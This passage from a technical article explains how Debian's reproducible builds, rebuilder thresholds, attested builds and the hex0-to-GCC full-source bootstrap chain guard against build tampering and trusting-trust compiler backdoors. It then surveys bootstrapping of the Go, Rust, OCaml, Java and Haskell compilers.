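Some differences are hard to trace even with diffoscope. Linkers usually compute a build ID from an executable's contents and store it in the file. Debian then moves the debugging information into a separate package. If two builds differed only in that information, the build IDs may be the only difference left in the published executables. Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, a message to Debian's developers, acknowledges that the automatic logs are not ideal here, because the real difference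 is probably in debugging packages that the comparison doesn't currently include.

Mismatches are worth investigating even though most turn out to be harmless. Levsen lists causes of mismatches and adds that backdoors might be among them. According to Reproducible Builds (2025), a build that had stopped being reproducible exposed a security fault in 2025, apparently not a deliberate one, in AppArmor, the part of many Linux systems that restricts what each program may do.

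### What independent rebuilders add

Without rebuilders, an attacker who controls a distribution's build machine can change a package and nobody else has anything to compare it with. Once several independent parties repeat the build and publish their results, the attacker must also corrupt enough of them, or else put the malicious code into the source, where every rebuilder will reproduce it faithfully. (The attacker behind the xz backdoor of 2024 took the second route.)

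This only protects people who check the results before installing something. Reproducible Builds' June 2026 report describes a demonstration in which Debian's installer checks them automatically. A program called repro-threshold intercepts each download and asks two independent rebuilders for a signed statement that they obtained the same package. If too few confirm it, the installation stops.

Requiring more rebuilders to agree makes it harder for an attacker to get a malicious update accepted, but easier to block a good one. Suppose a user consults n rebuilders and requires m of them to agree. An attacker who has already corrupted the distribution's own build must also corrupt m rebuilders, while a good update is blocked if n − m + 1 rebuilders refuse or go offline. If there are five rebuilders and all must agree, the attacker has to corrupt all five, but one broken server stops every update.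 If only three of the five must agree, the attacker has to corrupt three, and blocking a good update also takes three.

These numbers hold only if an attacker has to compromise each rebuilder separately. Levsen counted five or six rebuilderd installations for Debian, about five for Arch and one for Fedora, and asked for more because he didn't think people should trust only him. But if several of them rent machines from the same company, or all share a flaw in rebuilderd, one successful attack may be enough.

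A strict threshold also requires nearly everything on the computer to be reproducible, because an installation fails if any package it depends on is unconfirmed. In the example on Levsen's slides, 60 of a machine's 2,268 packages did not meet this condition.

### Debian's rule of May 2026

Debian's developers upload new packages to a collection called "unstable". Migration software then moves packages that meet certain conditions into "testing", which will become the next release, Debian 14 ("forky"). BornHack, a Danish hacker camp where Levsen also gave his talk, lists that release for 2027.

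Paul Gevers announced in Debian's *bits from the release team*, sent in May 2026, that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Since 9 May, the migration software has blocked new packages that rebuilders can't reproduce and packages already in testing that have stopped being reproducible.

A package that was in testing before the rule and has never been reproducible can stay there. Levsen says that the release team doesn't yet treat such packages as having a release-critical bug, and that its software won't remove them automatically. The rule is therefore narrower than some press coverage suggests. It's FOSS, for example, reported in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* that the software blocks any package that fails the check.

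The team also allows exceptions. Developers who can't fix a package can file a request explaining why, and Gevers expects the number of exceptions to fall over time. Levsen mentions that the team can ignore results for certain processor types and exempt whole groups of packages, as it currently does for udebs, the small packages that Debian's installer uses.

The rule counts a package as reproducible if rebuilderd, on reproduce.debian.net, can recreate the environment in the `.buildinfo` file and obtain the same package that Debian distributes. A package that contains the name of its build directory, for instance, can pass this test because the rebuilder used the same name, and still fail the stress test. Gevers notes that some people call the rebuild the easy test, and replies that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they run. He is right about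 tampering on Debian's build machines, but someone who builds the same source on a different system, with other versions of the tools, shouldn't expect the same bytes.

Levsen considers reaching 100% reproducibility a political decision, not a technical one. He expects the release team to be fairly liberal with forky, and suggested a goal of zero unreproducible packages in Debian's main collection for duke, the release after it.

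### How much of the software matches

Debian's reproducibility rate depends on which packages are counted, though people often quote a single percentage. Levsen gave these rates on 9 May 2026, from rebuilds of the packages Debian distributes. "Trixie" is Debian 13, the current stable release.

| Release | Packages counted | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| forky | Independent of processor type | 98.3% | 419 |
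| forky | For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky | For 64-bit ARM processors | 97.7% | 408 |
| forky | For 64-bit RISC-V processors | 91.6% | 338 |
| trixie | Independent of processor type | 91.7% | 2,001 |
| trixie | For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie, security updates | For 64-bit Intel and AMD processors | 82.7% | 15 |

It's FOSS reported a rate of 98.29% for forky, with 23,731 packages reproducible and 414 not. This covers only packages that are the same for every type of processor, such as scripts, fonts and documentation, so it leaves out compiled programs, including compilers. Fewer source packages failed on RISC-V than on Intel and AMD, so much of RISC-V's lower rate probably comes from packages with no result yet. The rate for security updates is more worrying in principle, since users have to install them quickly, but it is based on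 few packages.

The stress test gives a lower figure. In June 2026, Reproducible Builds listed 36,485 forky packages, or 95.4%, as reproducible on Intel and AMD processors, and 1,256, or 3.3%, as unreproducible. Most of the rest failed to build. This count combines processor-specific packages with the others, so its difference from the rates above doesn't isolate the effect of the harsher test.

The project's reports for June and July give no newer rate for all of Debian, but they describe smaller advances. The package for Debian's installer became reproducible for the first time, and so did every package in a ready-made minimal system based on unstable.

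Nix, the package manager used by NixOS, describes each package's complete build environment in a form that other machines can recreate. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) found in *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* that they could rebuild nearly everything, even from old versions. Byte-for-byte matches were much less common in the early years and reached up to 93% in 2024. Recreating the environment did not guarantee matching files, so developers also had to remove dates and other variation from individual packages.

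Old builds are harder to repeat on F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had previously confirmed as reproducible. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% matched overall. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. A match at publication doesn't guarantee that anyone can repeat the build five years later, because somebody has to keep the old tools and libraries available.

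The results are far worse on PyPI, the registry for Python packages, which supplies much of the software for machine learning. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,180 popular releases with two automatic rebuilding tools. 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the published package. Many of the others passed a weaker standard that ignores certain differences.

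Part of the reason is that Python has no equivalent of Debian's procedure. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, points out that PyPI has no defined way to do reproducible builds. He thinks others could set one up without any work from package publishers. He also thinks it is useful to record the build tools even when the bytes don't match, because if a tool later turns out to be compromised, people can find the packages built with it.

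### Attested builds

Repeating a build takes time and requires access to the source and a build process that produces the same bytes each time. With an attested build, the builder runs the build only once, inside a protected part of a processor, and the processor signs a record of what happened.

Reproducible Builds' *2026-05* (2026), a draft monthly report, quotes a description of one such system. The system uses a virtual machine that the processor isolates from the computer's owner. When the machine starts, the processor computes a short number, similar to a checksum, from the machine's software. The person who wants the build can check this number before sending the source code through an encrypted channel that ends inside the machine. After the build, the system computes a checksum of the build record, and the processor includes it in a signed report. A user who later downloads the program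 can check the report's signature against the chip manufacturer's published keys.

Instead of trusting the company that operates the build server, the user has to trust the chip manufacturer to protect its signing keys and to have designed the isolation properly. An attacker who breaks the isolation can obtain a valid signature for a false record. The user must also know what software the measured number stands for. In this system, the virtual machine image is reproducible, so other people can rebuild it and get the same number. The user can therefore rely on the signature instead of rebuilding the program, but checking the build environment still requires someone to rebuild the image.

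Muto and Suzaki (2026), in *Attestable Build Chain*, argue for recording builds in this way. They object that rebuilding can't confirm that the original build used the intended tools and inputs, and may repeat a compromised build without anyone noticing. Their framework instead produces evidence from the files that the build opens as it runs. This could reveal an unexpected program or input, but it wouldn't expose a compromised compiler that everyone expected to be there, since the record would correctly list that compiler by name.

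Bastin and Galowicz (2026) argue that building software on two separate platforms and comparing the results protects better against tampering during the build than a record of origin alone. They do this for DevGuard, a software security project, by building the same images on GitHub's platform and on German government infrastructure, then comparing the checksums. Their argument seems right for open software with a reproducible build, because an attacker would have to corrupt both platforms to produce a false result. An attested build is more useful when the source is secret or the build can't be reproduced bit for bit, provided that the user trusts the chip manufacturer.

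### The compiler that the rebuilders share

Debian's procedure is inherently vulnerable to the problem that Drexel and colleagues pointed out, a compromised compiler that every rebuilder uses. The `.buildinfo` file specifies an exact version of `gcc`, and each rebuilder installs that version's binary from Debian's archive. If that binary has a backdoor, additional rebuilders will only confirm the same tampered package.

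Someone would have to test the compiler separately, for example by diverse double-compiling. Rebuilding Debian's own `gcc` package in the ordinary way can't replace that test, because the recorded build environment includes an earlier `gcc` binary, which the rebuilder has to install first.

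## Starting from a few hundred bytes that a person can read

A rebuild that doesn't rely on an earlier `gcc` binary has to start with a program simple enough to make and check without a compiler. In the stage0 project, which Jeremiah Orians started, that program is hex0. All it does is read pairs of hexadecimal (base-16) digits from a text file, ignoring spaces and comments, and write the byte that each pair stands for. The instructions of the 42 program, typed into a text file as B8 01 00 00 00 and so on, are valid input for hex0.

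### Reading the seed against a manual

Orians wrote hex0 in its own notation. In *hex0.hex0* (Orians, 2016), a version for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, a comment beside each instruction gives its assembly language. These four instructions are central to the conversion:

| Bytes | Comment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 48 83 E8 30 | `sub $0x30,%rax` | Turns the character for a digit from 0 to 9 into its value |
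| 49 C1 E6 04 | `shl $0x4,%r14` | Multiplies the first digit of the pair by 16 |
| 4C 01 F0 | `add %r14,%rax` | Adds the second digit |
| 88 04 25 9A 01 60 00 | `mov %al,0x60019a` | Puts the result in memory, ready for output |

Suppose the input is 2A. Computers store text as numbers, and the number for the character "2" is 50. One instruction subtracts 48, which leaves 2. Another subtracts 55 from 65, the number for "A", which leaves 10. The program then multiplies 2 by 16, adds 10 and writes a byte with the value 42.

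The comments have no effect on the processor, so a careful reader looks up the bytes in the processor manual. In the first row, 48 means that the instruction works on 64-bit numbers, and 83 means arithmetic with a one-byte constant. E8 selects subtraction and the register called rax, and 30 is the constant, which is 48 in decimal. If someone changed E8 to C0, the processor would add instead of subtracting, but the comment would still be `sub`.

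Jumps take more work to check, because the reader has to do a sum for each one. Near the start of the program are the bytes 74 26, with a comment that they jump to address 6000A4 if two values are equal. The second byte, 26, is the number of bytes to skip, written in base 16. The next instruction is at address 60007E, and 7E plus 26 is A4, so the comment is right.

The seed can also build itself, because hex0's source is written in hex0, but this proves little, since Thompson's tampered compiler also reproduced itself exactly. Unlike C, hex0 can be translated in only one way, so any two programs that convert hexadecimal digits correctly must write the same bytes. A tester can compare the seed with the output of an unrelated tool, or work out the bytes on paper. The GNU Guix manual gives a one-line command that strips the comments with `sed` and converts the digits with `xxd`, two common Unix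 tools. Because the digits correspond directly to the bytes, Guix considers the 357-byte seed to be source code and calls its bootstrap "full-source".

In the mailing-list message *Re: Using hex programs* (Orians, 2021), Orians estimated that checking the seed binaries by hand takes about two days, entering them by hand takes two hours, and rebuilding them with `sed` and `xxd` takes ten seconds. The last method relies on the tester's existing copies of those tools. Orians also explained why the collection of seeds carries a warning never to trust anything in it. He wrote that he could be "an evil genius" who had tampered with the binaries, and that he wanted people to discover any tampering as fast as possible so that nobody would have much reason to compromise him.

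### Why the published sizes differ

Published accounts give different sizes for the seed, including 357, 256 and 181 bytes. These are all sizes of the hex0 program, for different processors and years. *commencement* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2022), a proposed change to Guix, lists the first four sizes below.

| Size in bytes | Processor | Version |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | Knight, a simple design that stage0 uses as a virtual machine | 2022 |
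| 357 | 32-bit Intel and AMD (x86) | 2022, the version in Guix's announcement of 2023 |
| 431 | 64-bit Intel and AMD | 2022 |
| 526 | 64-bit ARM | 2022 |
| 256 | 32-bit Intel and AMD | 2023 |
| 181 | 32-bit Intel and AMD | 2024, the version in StageX |

Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2024) record a December 2024 discussion of the latest reduction. One of the developers, Andrius Štikonas, had noticed that eight bytes of the file's header were identical to eight bytes of the table that normally follows it, and had made the two overlap. The 52-byte header and 32-byte table now take up 76 bytes instead of 84, which leaves 105 bytes for the program's instructions. The biggest saving probably came from a different algorithm by another contributor.

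Someone asked whether such tricks might make the seed harder for people to audit, and Orians agreed that they could. Štikonas replied that 181 bytes are still far simpler to read than 357. He is probably right about the total effort, but even an experienced colleague had asked him why the overlapping header worked.

The sizes also leave out other binaries that a chain may need at the start, such as kaem, a minimal shell that runs a list of commands from a file.

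### From hexadecimal to C

Askayo, Štikonas and colleagues (2021), in *parts.rst*, document the chain that the live-bootstrap project builds on hex0. These are its main steps:

| Program | Language of its source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex1 | hex0 | One-character labels, so that nobody has to count the bytes in a jump |
| hex2 | hex1 | Labels of any length and more kinds of address |
| M0 | hex2 | Names for instructions |
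| cc_x86 | M0 | A compiler for a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | That part of C | A compiler for a larger part of C, with output for six types of processor |
| M1 and a new hex2 | C | An assembler and linker that work for all those types |
| GNU Mes | C and Scheme | A C compiler capable of building tcc |
| tcc | C | Nearly all of standard C |
| GCC 4.0.4 | C | An optimising C compiler |
| GCC 4.7.4 | C | A C++ compiler |
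| GCC 10.4 and 13.1 | C++ | Modern C and C++ |

The same jump in the first four notations shows how the early steps help:

```
hex0    74 14
hex1    0F84 %b
hex2    74 !loop_options_done
M0      je %loop_options_done
```

In the hex0 line, the programmer has worked out that the jump must skip 20 bytes, or 14 in base 16. Anyone who inserts an instruction between the jump and its destination has to count again. In hex1, the programmer marks the destination with the letter b and hex1 calculates the distance. hex2 allows a descriptive name instead of a single letter. M0 has a single keyword, DEFINE, which the programmer uses to give the bytes 0F84 the name `je`. M0 replaces words with bytes and leaves hex2 to calculate the addresses.

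That is enough to write cc_x86 in assembly language. In this chain, cc_x86 compiles only one C program, M2-Planet. Developers need separate programs for each type of processor before M2-Planet, but most of the source from M2-Planet on is the same for all of them.

M2-Planet compiles the GNU Mes interpreter for Scheme, a language of the Lisp family. An interpreter runs a program directly instead of translating it into a binary first. According to GNU Guix, this one has about 5,000 lines of simple C. The C compiler in Mes, MesCC, is written in Scheme, so it needs only the interpreter to run. MesCC first recompiles the interpreter, which makes the interpreter faster and less buggy.

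Frans Faase traced this part of the chain in *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap*. He found Mes slow, as expected of a compiler that runs inside an interpreter. He suspects it is overkill for this step, and he explored replacing it with a simpler language.

MesCC can't compile the standard release of tcc, the small compiler that Wheeler used in his first trial of diverse double-compiling, so it compiles an older version with 27 patches. The chain then recompiles that version three times to restore features such as 64-bit integers and numbers with fractions, before building the standard release.

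### From tcc to a modern GCC

tcc can't build a current GCC either, because GCC has needed a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 of 2013. Live-bootstrap therefore goes back to GCC 4.0.4, which tcc can compile, and uses it to build 4.7.4, the last version written in C. That version includes a C++ compiler, which can build GCC up to version 10, and GCC 10 can build version 13. Guix takes a different route through GCC 2.95.3 and later 4.9.4.

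Newer processors make this harder. According to GNU Guix, GCC already required C++ by the time it supported RISC-V, an open processor design. Developers had to add RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5, an older version without it, and to the early version of tcc.

GCC's build also uses a shell, the tool `make` and several programs that generate other source files. Many projects publish the generated files with their source so that users don't have to run the generators. Live-bootstrap deletes these files and regenerates them. For example, the source of bison, a program that generates parsers, includes a parser generated by bison itself. The developers start with a parser written by hand in C, use it to build a bison that can process a simplified grammar, and use that bison to process the full one. Automake 1.7 and autoconf 2.54 depend on each other, so the developers patched out two lines to remove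 the circular dependency. Some of the generators need Perl, which live-bootstrap builds in seven successive versions.

### Guix, live-bootstrap and StageX

Guix has reduced the size of its trusted binaries in several steps. In an early announcement, Guix estimated that traditional distributions started from about 550 megabytes of binaries and that Guix started from 250. An older edition of the Guix manual gives the size as about 145 megabytes after Mes replaced the ready-made GCC, linker and C library. *Finding the Bottom Turtle*, a blog post from before the full-source bootstrap, puts the next stage at about 60 megabytes.

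In 2023 Guix's developers announced that more than 22,000 packages traced back to the 357-byte seed. But they pointed out that Guix still used a 25-megabyte binary of Guile, a Scheme interpreter, to run the first builds. That binary is about 73,000 times the size of the seed. It also ran the shell and basic utilities for the early steps, which the developers had rewritten in Scheme. No C compiler is derived from it, but it handles the files the compilers are built from, so a malicious copy could alter those files. Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More* reports that the January 2026 release further reduced the prebuilt code Guix needs.

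live-bootstrap does without Guile and can even start without an operating system. Its first program, builder-hex0, is a boot loader written in hex0. It reads the source of a small kernel from the disk, about 2,400 lines of annotated hexadecimal, converts it and starts it. This kernel keeps its files in memory and has its own simple shell, and it runs the chain as far as tcc. tcc then compiles Fiwix, a much simpler relative of Linux 2.0. On Fiwix the chain builds GCC 4.0.4, which compiles Linux 4.14, and Linux runs the rest. The developers chose Linux 4.14 because later versions demand newer build tools. They also removed four drivers that contained binary code.

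StageX, a project that publishes software in container images (packaged file systems that run on top of an existing kernel), starts from the 181-byte seed. According to StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping*, the first stage builds the basic tools and M2-Planet, and the second follows live-bootstrap up to GCC 13.1. These tools are all 32-bit, so StageX then builds compilers that run on 32-bit systems but produce 64-bit programs, and uses them to build 64-bit tools. The images for the four stages grow from about 2 megabytes to about 1 gigabyte. StageX publishes an image only after at least two maintainers, on different hardware, get the same checksum.

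All three depend on Mes, which has few developers. Version 0.27.1 consisted of 53 commits by four people over one year (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025, *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released*). In January 2026, developers in Guix's IRC channel called Mes's 64-bit support poor and said that RISC-V was the only 64-bit processor type on which the chain could reach tcc and GCC (*IRC channel logs*, 2026). This matters more as 32-bit support disappears. In June, a contributor wrote there that he was working on a chain that needs only 64-bit support, because some distributions had disabled 32-bit programs and his own laptop's processor couldn't run them. He had adapted the RISC-V route to 64-bit ARM.

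### What lies under the seed

Even a seed that someone has checked byte by byte needs a kernel to read and write files for it. Masters, the developer of builder-hex0, listed the requests that the early programs make to the kernel. The first version of kaem makes seven kinds of request, such as opening a file or starting another program, and the programs up to the later C tools add only seven more. A very small kernel can handle so few requests, but a tampered one could still attack the build by passing hex0 different bytes from those on the disk.

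Guix and StageX rely on the kernel of the machine that runs the build. Live-bootstrap does too if the user starts it on an existing system, but not if it boots from builder-hex0. Stage0-uefi, described in *UEFI port of stage0*, also runs without a host kernel, but it uses the file and memory functions of UEFI, the firmware that starts most modern PCs. *stage0 posix* calls the problem solved "up to the firmware level" and invites hardware developers to continue down to the transistors.

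Somebody also has to put the source files on the disk. According to live-bootstrap's instructions, this currently requires another computer, which remains an unsolved problem. Since April 2024, users have generated the boot loader from hex0 source, with ordinary tools or by hand, instead of receiving it as a binary (Googulator, 2024, *Update Pythonless bootstrap instructions*). The chain builds a checksum program early on to check the source files it will compile. But the expected checksums are on the same disk, so a malicious computer could change both. To rule this out, a user would have to check the disk on other machines.

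The processor and its firmware come before any of this. *Finding the Bottom Turtle* points out that firmware sets up a PC's hardware before the user's first instruction runs, and that some firmware stays active afterwards. System management mode can run code on Intel and AMD processors without the operating system detecting it. The Intel Management Engine and AMD's Platform Security Processor are separate small processors with access to the rest of the machine. The post proposes doing the first steps on very simple hardware with no firmware, then building firmware for a better machine, and so on until a machine is powerful enough to compile GCC. That machine could then compile programs for ordinary PCs. Those PCs would still run the programs on untrusted firmware, but the binaries would be sound.

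Nobody has built all of that arrangement. An easier precaution is to repeat the same chain on different kinds of machine and compare the results, as StageX does with processors from different manufacturers. An attacker would then have to tamper with both kinds of processor in matching ways, so that each detects obscure programs such as hex1 and changes them without breaking them.

### How much people have actually audited

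Live-bootstrap aims to build a usable Linux system from "only human-auditable, and wherever possible, human-written, source code". According to its instructions, what counts as "human-auditable" is a matter of discretion. In practice, the project judges files by type, rejecting binaries other than the seeds, generated configuration scripts, generated parsers, anything that a build downloads without a chance to check it first, and software without a free licence. A file can meet all these rules without anyone having read it. The project considers Guix's chain less strict because many Guix packages use the kinds of files that live-bootstrap rejects.

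GNU's manual for Mes goes further and says that people must review the seeds. The best evidence of an outside check is Faase's work. He wrote a replacement for hex0 in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, and used it to turn the published hex0 source into a file identical to the seed. He then wrote an emulator (a program that imitates a processor) with only the instructions that the early programs use, partly to see whether any other binaries took part. It was too slow to compile Mes, so he instead recorded the requests that the real programs made to the kernel. From these records, he published lists of every process and source file up to the first tcc, for 32-bit and 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

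This is good evidence that the seed matches its source and that no undeclared binary enters the chain before tcc. It also identifies exactly which files a reviewer should read, but it isn't a review of what they do. Faase came across bugs in M2-Mesoplanet, one of the early C tools, when he tried to write a compiler with it. The developers also question each other's changes, as they did over the overlapping header, but they are the same few people who write the code.

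StageX provides weaker evidence than it claims. It calls matching seed hashes from several distributions "definitive proof" that the seed hides nothing, but they prove only that everyone has the same 181 bytes, which someone still has to read. It also says that a compiler that rebuilds itself identically hasn't been tampered with, although Thompson's backdoored compiler passed that test.

Debian counts about 11,700 lines of C and assembly language in the package that includes Orians' commented hex0, and about 35,600 lines of C and Lisp in the one that includes Mes' *BOOTSTRAP* file. Some of this code is probably not needed for any one bootstrap. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read it all in roughly 240 hours, or six working weeks. A small group could do that and publish its notes. GCC and Linux would be impractical to audit this way because they run to millions of lines. At the same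 speed, one person would need about twelve years to read five million lines, and longer to check them carefully for deliberate backdoors.

If the seed, the machine and the preparation can be trusted, a backdoor in the finished GCC must therefore have come from source code that people can read, because the build didn't start from an existing compiler binary that could have passed it on. A GCC built this way would also be a good second compiler for testing Debian's `gcc` by diverse double-compiling, although the two could share a fault from the old GCC source that both descend from. People may still not have read the source code, since live-bootstrap's list of unsuitable files wouldn't exclude a compiler that an AI system had written as ordinary source code.

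## Compilers written in their own language

A GCC built up from hex0 can compile C and C++, but it can't build the standard compilers for Rust, OCaml, Java or Haskell, because those are written in the languages they compile. *Debootstrapping without Archeology* (Courant, Lepiller and Scherer, 2022) describes how this happens. Designers write the first compiler for a new language in an existing language. Once it works, they write another in the new language, compile it with the first and keep the binary. They then use each version to compile the next, so nobody needs the original any more.

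Once a compiler can compile itself, the original compiler can disappear. According to a contributor to the forum discussion *Understanding how the Rust compiler is built*, the first Rust compiler was written in OCaml, and Rust's developers later deleted it. The contributor had also read that the early compiler written in Rust was so buggy that its developers replaced the working binary every few days. If so, hundreds or even thousands of compilers lie between the first self-hosting version and Rust 1.0, and repeating every step would be impractical even with all the source code.

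There are still several ways to build such a compiler from source. People can build its old versions in order, starting from one written in another language. They can also write a second compiler, write a simple interpreter that runs the existing compiler once, or revive abandoned programs that used to be able to build it.

### Go: replaying old versions

Replaying old versions is easiest if the developers have kept the path short. Go 1.4 was the last version whose compiler was written in C. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) explains that the build of Go 1.10 started from Go 1.4 and the build of Go 1.21 starts from Go 1.17. The shortest path from C to Go 1.21 therefore probably has three compilers: Go 1.4, 1.17 and 1.21.

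Each new release goes through three rounds of compiling. The older compiler compiles the new source to produce what Cox calls toolchain1. Toolchain1 compiles the same source to produce toolchain2, which compiles it again to produce toolchain3. By the reasoning behind Wheeler's test, toolchain2 and toolchain3 should be identical, because toolchain1 and toolchain2 are binaries of the same program.

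The developers began working towards this in Go 1.10 and finished with Go 1.21 in August 2023. One difficulty was that the linker sorts some items by size, and a sorting routine may put either of two equal-sized items first. A compiler that used the old version's routine could therefore order them differently from one that used the new version's. The developers copied the new routine into the source that the old compiler translates, so that both compilers use it.

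Since Go 1.21, the finished toolchain depends only on its source code, whatever compiler, operating system or processor the rebuilder starts with. Cox points out that only programs that build themselves can achieve this. A Debian rebuilder needs the same version of `gcc` as the first builder, but a Go rebuilder can start with any suitable Go compiler, because a compiler built from the new source produces the final files.

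Google builds every Go release on both Linux and Windows, and publishes it only if the results match. It also provides a program that repeats the published builds, and Go (2026) posts the results daily. Cox used a Mac to rebuild the Go package from Ubuntu, a Linux distribution. After he copied two of Ubuntu's settings, the compiler and its tools matched Ubuntu's bit for bit, although he used no Ubuntu software. However, he started from an existing copy of Go 1.17, so a self-copying backdoor in that version could have reached both builds. According to Cox, a build that starts from Go 1.4 produces the same files. Anyone who confirms this has in effect applied diverse double-compiling.

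An independent service called Source Spotter also rebuilds Go's releases. Its developer reports in *verifying go reproducible builds* that Google accidentally built the ARM version of Go 1.21.0 with a different setting from other releases. The Mac versions were harder to check because they carry a digital signature that only Google can make, so a verifier has to strip it before comparing the files. The developer used Google's code for this, at first without knowing whether it could also strip out a backdoor, and later learned enough about the file format to be confident in the code.

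### Rust: a second compiler

Rust has no usable equivalent of Go 1.4, so John Hodge wrote mrustc, a Rust compiler in C++. Its main purpose is to compile rustc, the standard compiler. It can be simpler than rustc because it assumes its input is correct. For example, it has no borrow checker, the part of rustc that rejects programs that might misuse memory. Courant and colleagues explain that the information the borrow checker computes doesn't affect how a program behaves when it runs. mrustc translates Rust into C and leaves most of the optimisation to GCC. Its documentation, copied by the software index ecosyste.ms, describes it as unsuitable for everyday use because of its "terrible error messages".

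mrustc can build only certain versions of rustc, and each of those has to build the next. In the path that Courant and colleagues describe, mrustc builds version 1.39.0, and 17 further builds lead to 1.56. At about three hours each on a good machine, that takes roughly two days. David Tolnay, who completed an earlier path in 2019, warns in *Bootstrapping rustc from source* that reaching version 1.40 takes 120 gigabytes of disk space.

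The path gets longer with every release of Rust unless someone extends mrustc to support a newer one. By May 2025, mrustc could build rustc 1.74.0. A 2026 recipe from Gentoo, a Linux distribution whose users mostly compile their own software, uses mrustc to build rustc 1.90.0 directly. The recipe then uses that rustc to compile itself again, because mrustc doesn't produce well-optimised programs.

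This work depends heavily on one person. ecosyste.ms counts 5,625 changes to mrustc by 53 people, and its figure for how evenly the changes are spread among them implies that one person made all but 155. Another problem is that rustc 1.29 and earlier no longer build on modern systems, because they rely on an outdated interface to OpenSSL, an encryption library.

It is less clear whether a rustc built this way matches the official one. One participant in *Pre-PEP*, a discussion about using Rust in Python, said that the two paths produce identical binaries and that this rules out Thompson's attack, but gave no evidence. When Tolnay announced his path in *Compile rustc entirely from sources, no binaries*, its results did not yet match the official releases.

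In January 2022, rlee287 set out to test rustc 1.54.0 by diverse double-compiling, with mrustc as the second compiler (*rustc build comparison notes*, 2022). rlee287 first checked whether rustc could rebuild itself identically, and it couldn't. In the first file examined, the machine code was the same, but the two builds had recorded different directory names. A compiler option removed this difference, but the notes end before mrustc is used.

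The claim of identical binaries may be true for some versions. mrustc's documentation calls its builds of rustc after 1.19.0 repeatable and refers to a test script. Android's instructions for building rustc 1.34.2 through mrustc include a comparison, and advise anyone who sees a difference to delete the generated files and try again. But Debian's package of rustc 1.85 was still failing Reproducible Builds' stress test in August 2025. Published checksums that match an official release would settle the question. Until then, mrustc can replace the official compiler but provides little evidence about whether the official binaries are clean.

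### OCaml: an interpreter that runs the compiler once

Writing a second compiler is a lot of work, so in a project called Camlboot, Courant and colleagues wrote an interpreter for OCaml instead. The interpreter is slow, but it only has to run the existing compiler long enough to produce a normal copy of that compiler.

OCaml's source comes with ready-made binaries of ocamlc, one of its two standard compilers, and ocamllex, a tool that generates part of the compiler's source. Both binaries are in bytecode, instructions for an interpreter written in C. Camlboot replaces them in these steps:

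1. GCC builds the bytecode interpreter.
2. A compiler called minicomp, which the team wrote in Scheme, compiles a small subset of OCaml. It compiles the team's other program, interp.
3. interp can run nearly any OCaml program directly from its source. It runs ocamlopt, the other standard compiler, which compiles interp into a faster form.
4. The faster interp runs ocamlopt again, and ocamlopt compiles ocamlc.
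5. ocamlc produces new copies of the two binaries.

Before the third step speeds it up, interp runs ocamlopt 27,500 times slower than normal. The whole process takes less than four hours, compared with under two minutes for an ordinary build. interp has about 3,000 lines. The final design took about two months of one person's time, split equally between interp and minicomp and not counting earlier attempts. It took so little time partly because interp doesn't check types, since an OCaml program that passes the type checker runs the same way without those checks.

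The team then used Camlboot for diverse double-compiling and got files identical to those that OCaml's developers distribute with version 4.07.1. This is better evidence than Wheeler's trials gave, because the suspect binaries came from someone else. Courant and colleagues regard it as proof that there was no trusting-trust attack. But the proof relies on existing binaries of GCC and Guile, and would fail if either had inserted a backdoor matching one in OCaml.

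Camlboot has not kept up with newer versions of OCaml. Versions 4.08 and later use Menhir, a parser generator that is itself an OCaml program. The team confirmed that OCaml 4.07 can compile Menhir, but left the remaining steps for later. Participants in a more recent forum discussion, *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, still put Camlboot's limit at about 4.07.

### Java: reviving abandoned programs

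Java's standard compiler is a Java program, so it needs a Java virtual machine to run. The virtual machine needs a library that is also written in Java. In 2017 Ricardo Wurmus found a way to break this circular dependency using old programs. *Nix finally has a source-bootstrapped OpenJDK* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the current path.

| Program | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Jikes 1.22, a Java compiler in C++ | Compiles GNU Classpath 0.93, an old free version of Java's library |
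| JamVM 1.5.1, a virtual machine in C | Runs Java programs with that library |
| Ant and ecj, a build tool and a compiler in Java | Build newer versions of the library and the other tools |
| IcedTea 2.6.13 and 3.19.0 | Provide OpenJDK 7 and 8, versions of the standard Java system |
| OpenJDK 9 to 25 | Each builds the next |

The old versions are needed because Classpath 0.93 is the last that Jikes can compile, and JamVM 1.5.1 is the last that works with a version of Classpath that doesn't need ecj.

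Zakaria counted 19 builds of the full Java system and 14 earlier packages. Together with their dependencies, they add 876 build steps. The usual Nix package collection adds only two, because it downloads a 135-megabyte Java binary. This path to Java also requires a Rust compiler, because the OpenJDK 8 build needs a graphics library that depends on another library, which now needs a Rust tool.

Wurmus originally contributed the path to Guix as a series of 22 patches. Courtès (2017), another Guix developer, reviewed them and thought the path looked "future proof" because its oldest tools need little beyond C, C++ and standard Unix functions. Courant and colleagues are more worried that old software won't work on new types of processor. The path has lasted so far, growing from OpenJDK 8 to OpenJDK 25 in nine years. But people have to keep it working, and Bootstrappable Builds notes that the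 original developers have abandoned most of the programs it needs.

### What blocks Haskell

None of these approaches has worked for GHC, the standard Haskell compiler. In the IRC logs that Guix publishes, Orians still called it a major bootstrapping problem in December 2024. Wurmus (2017) points out in his slides that every version is written in Haskell and needs the previous version to compile it. A contributor to the forum discussion *What’s needed to bootstrap GHC with hugs?* knew of no available compiler that could build even version 0.29.

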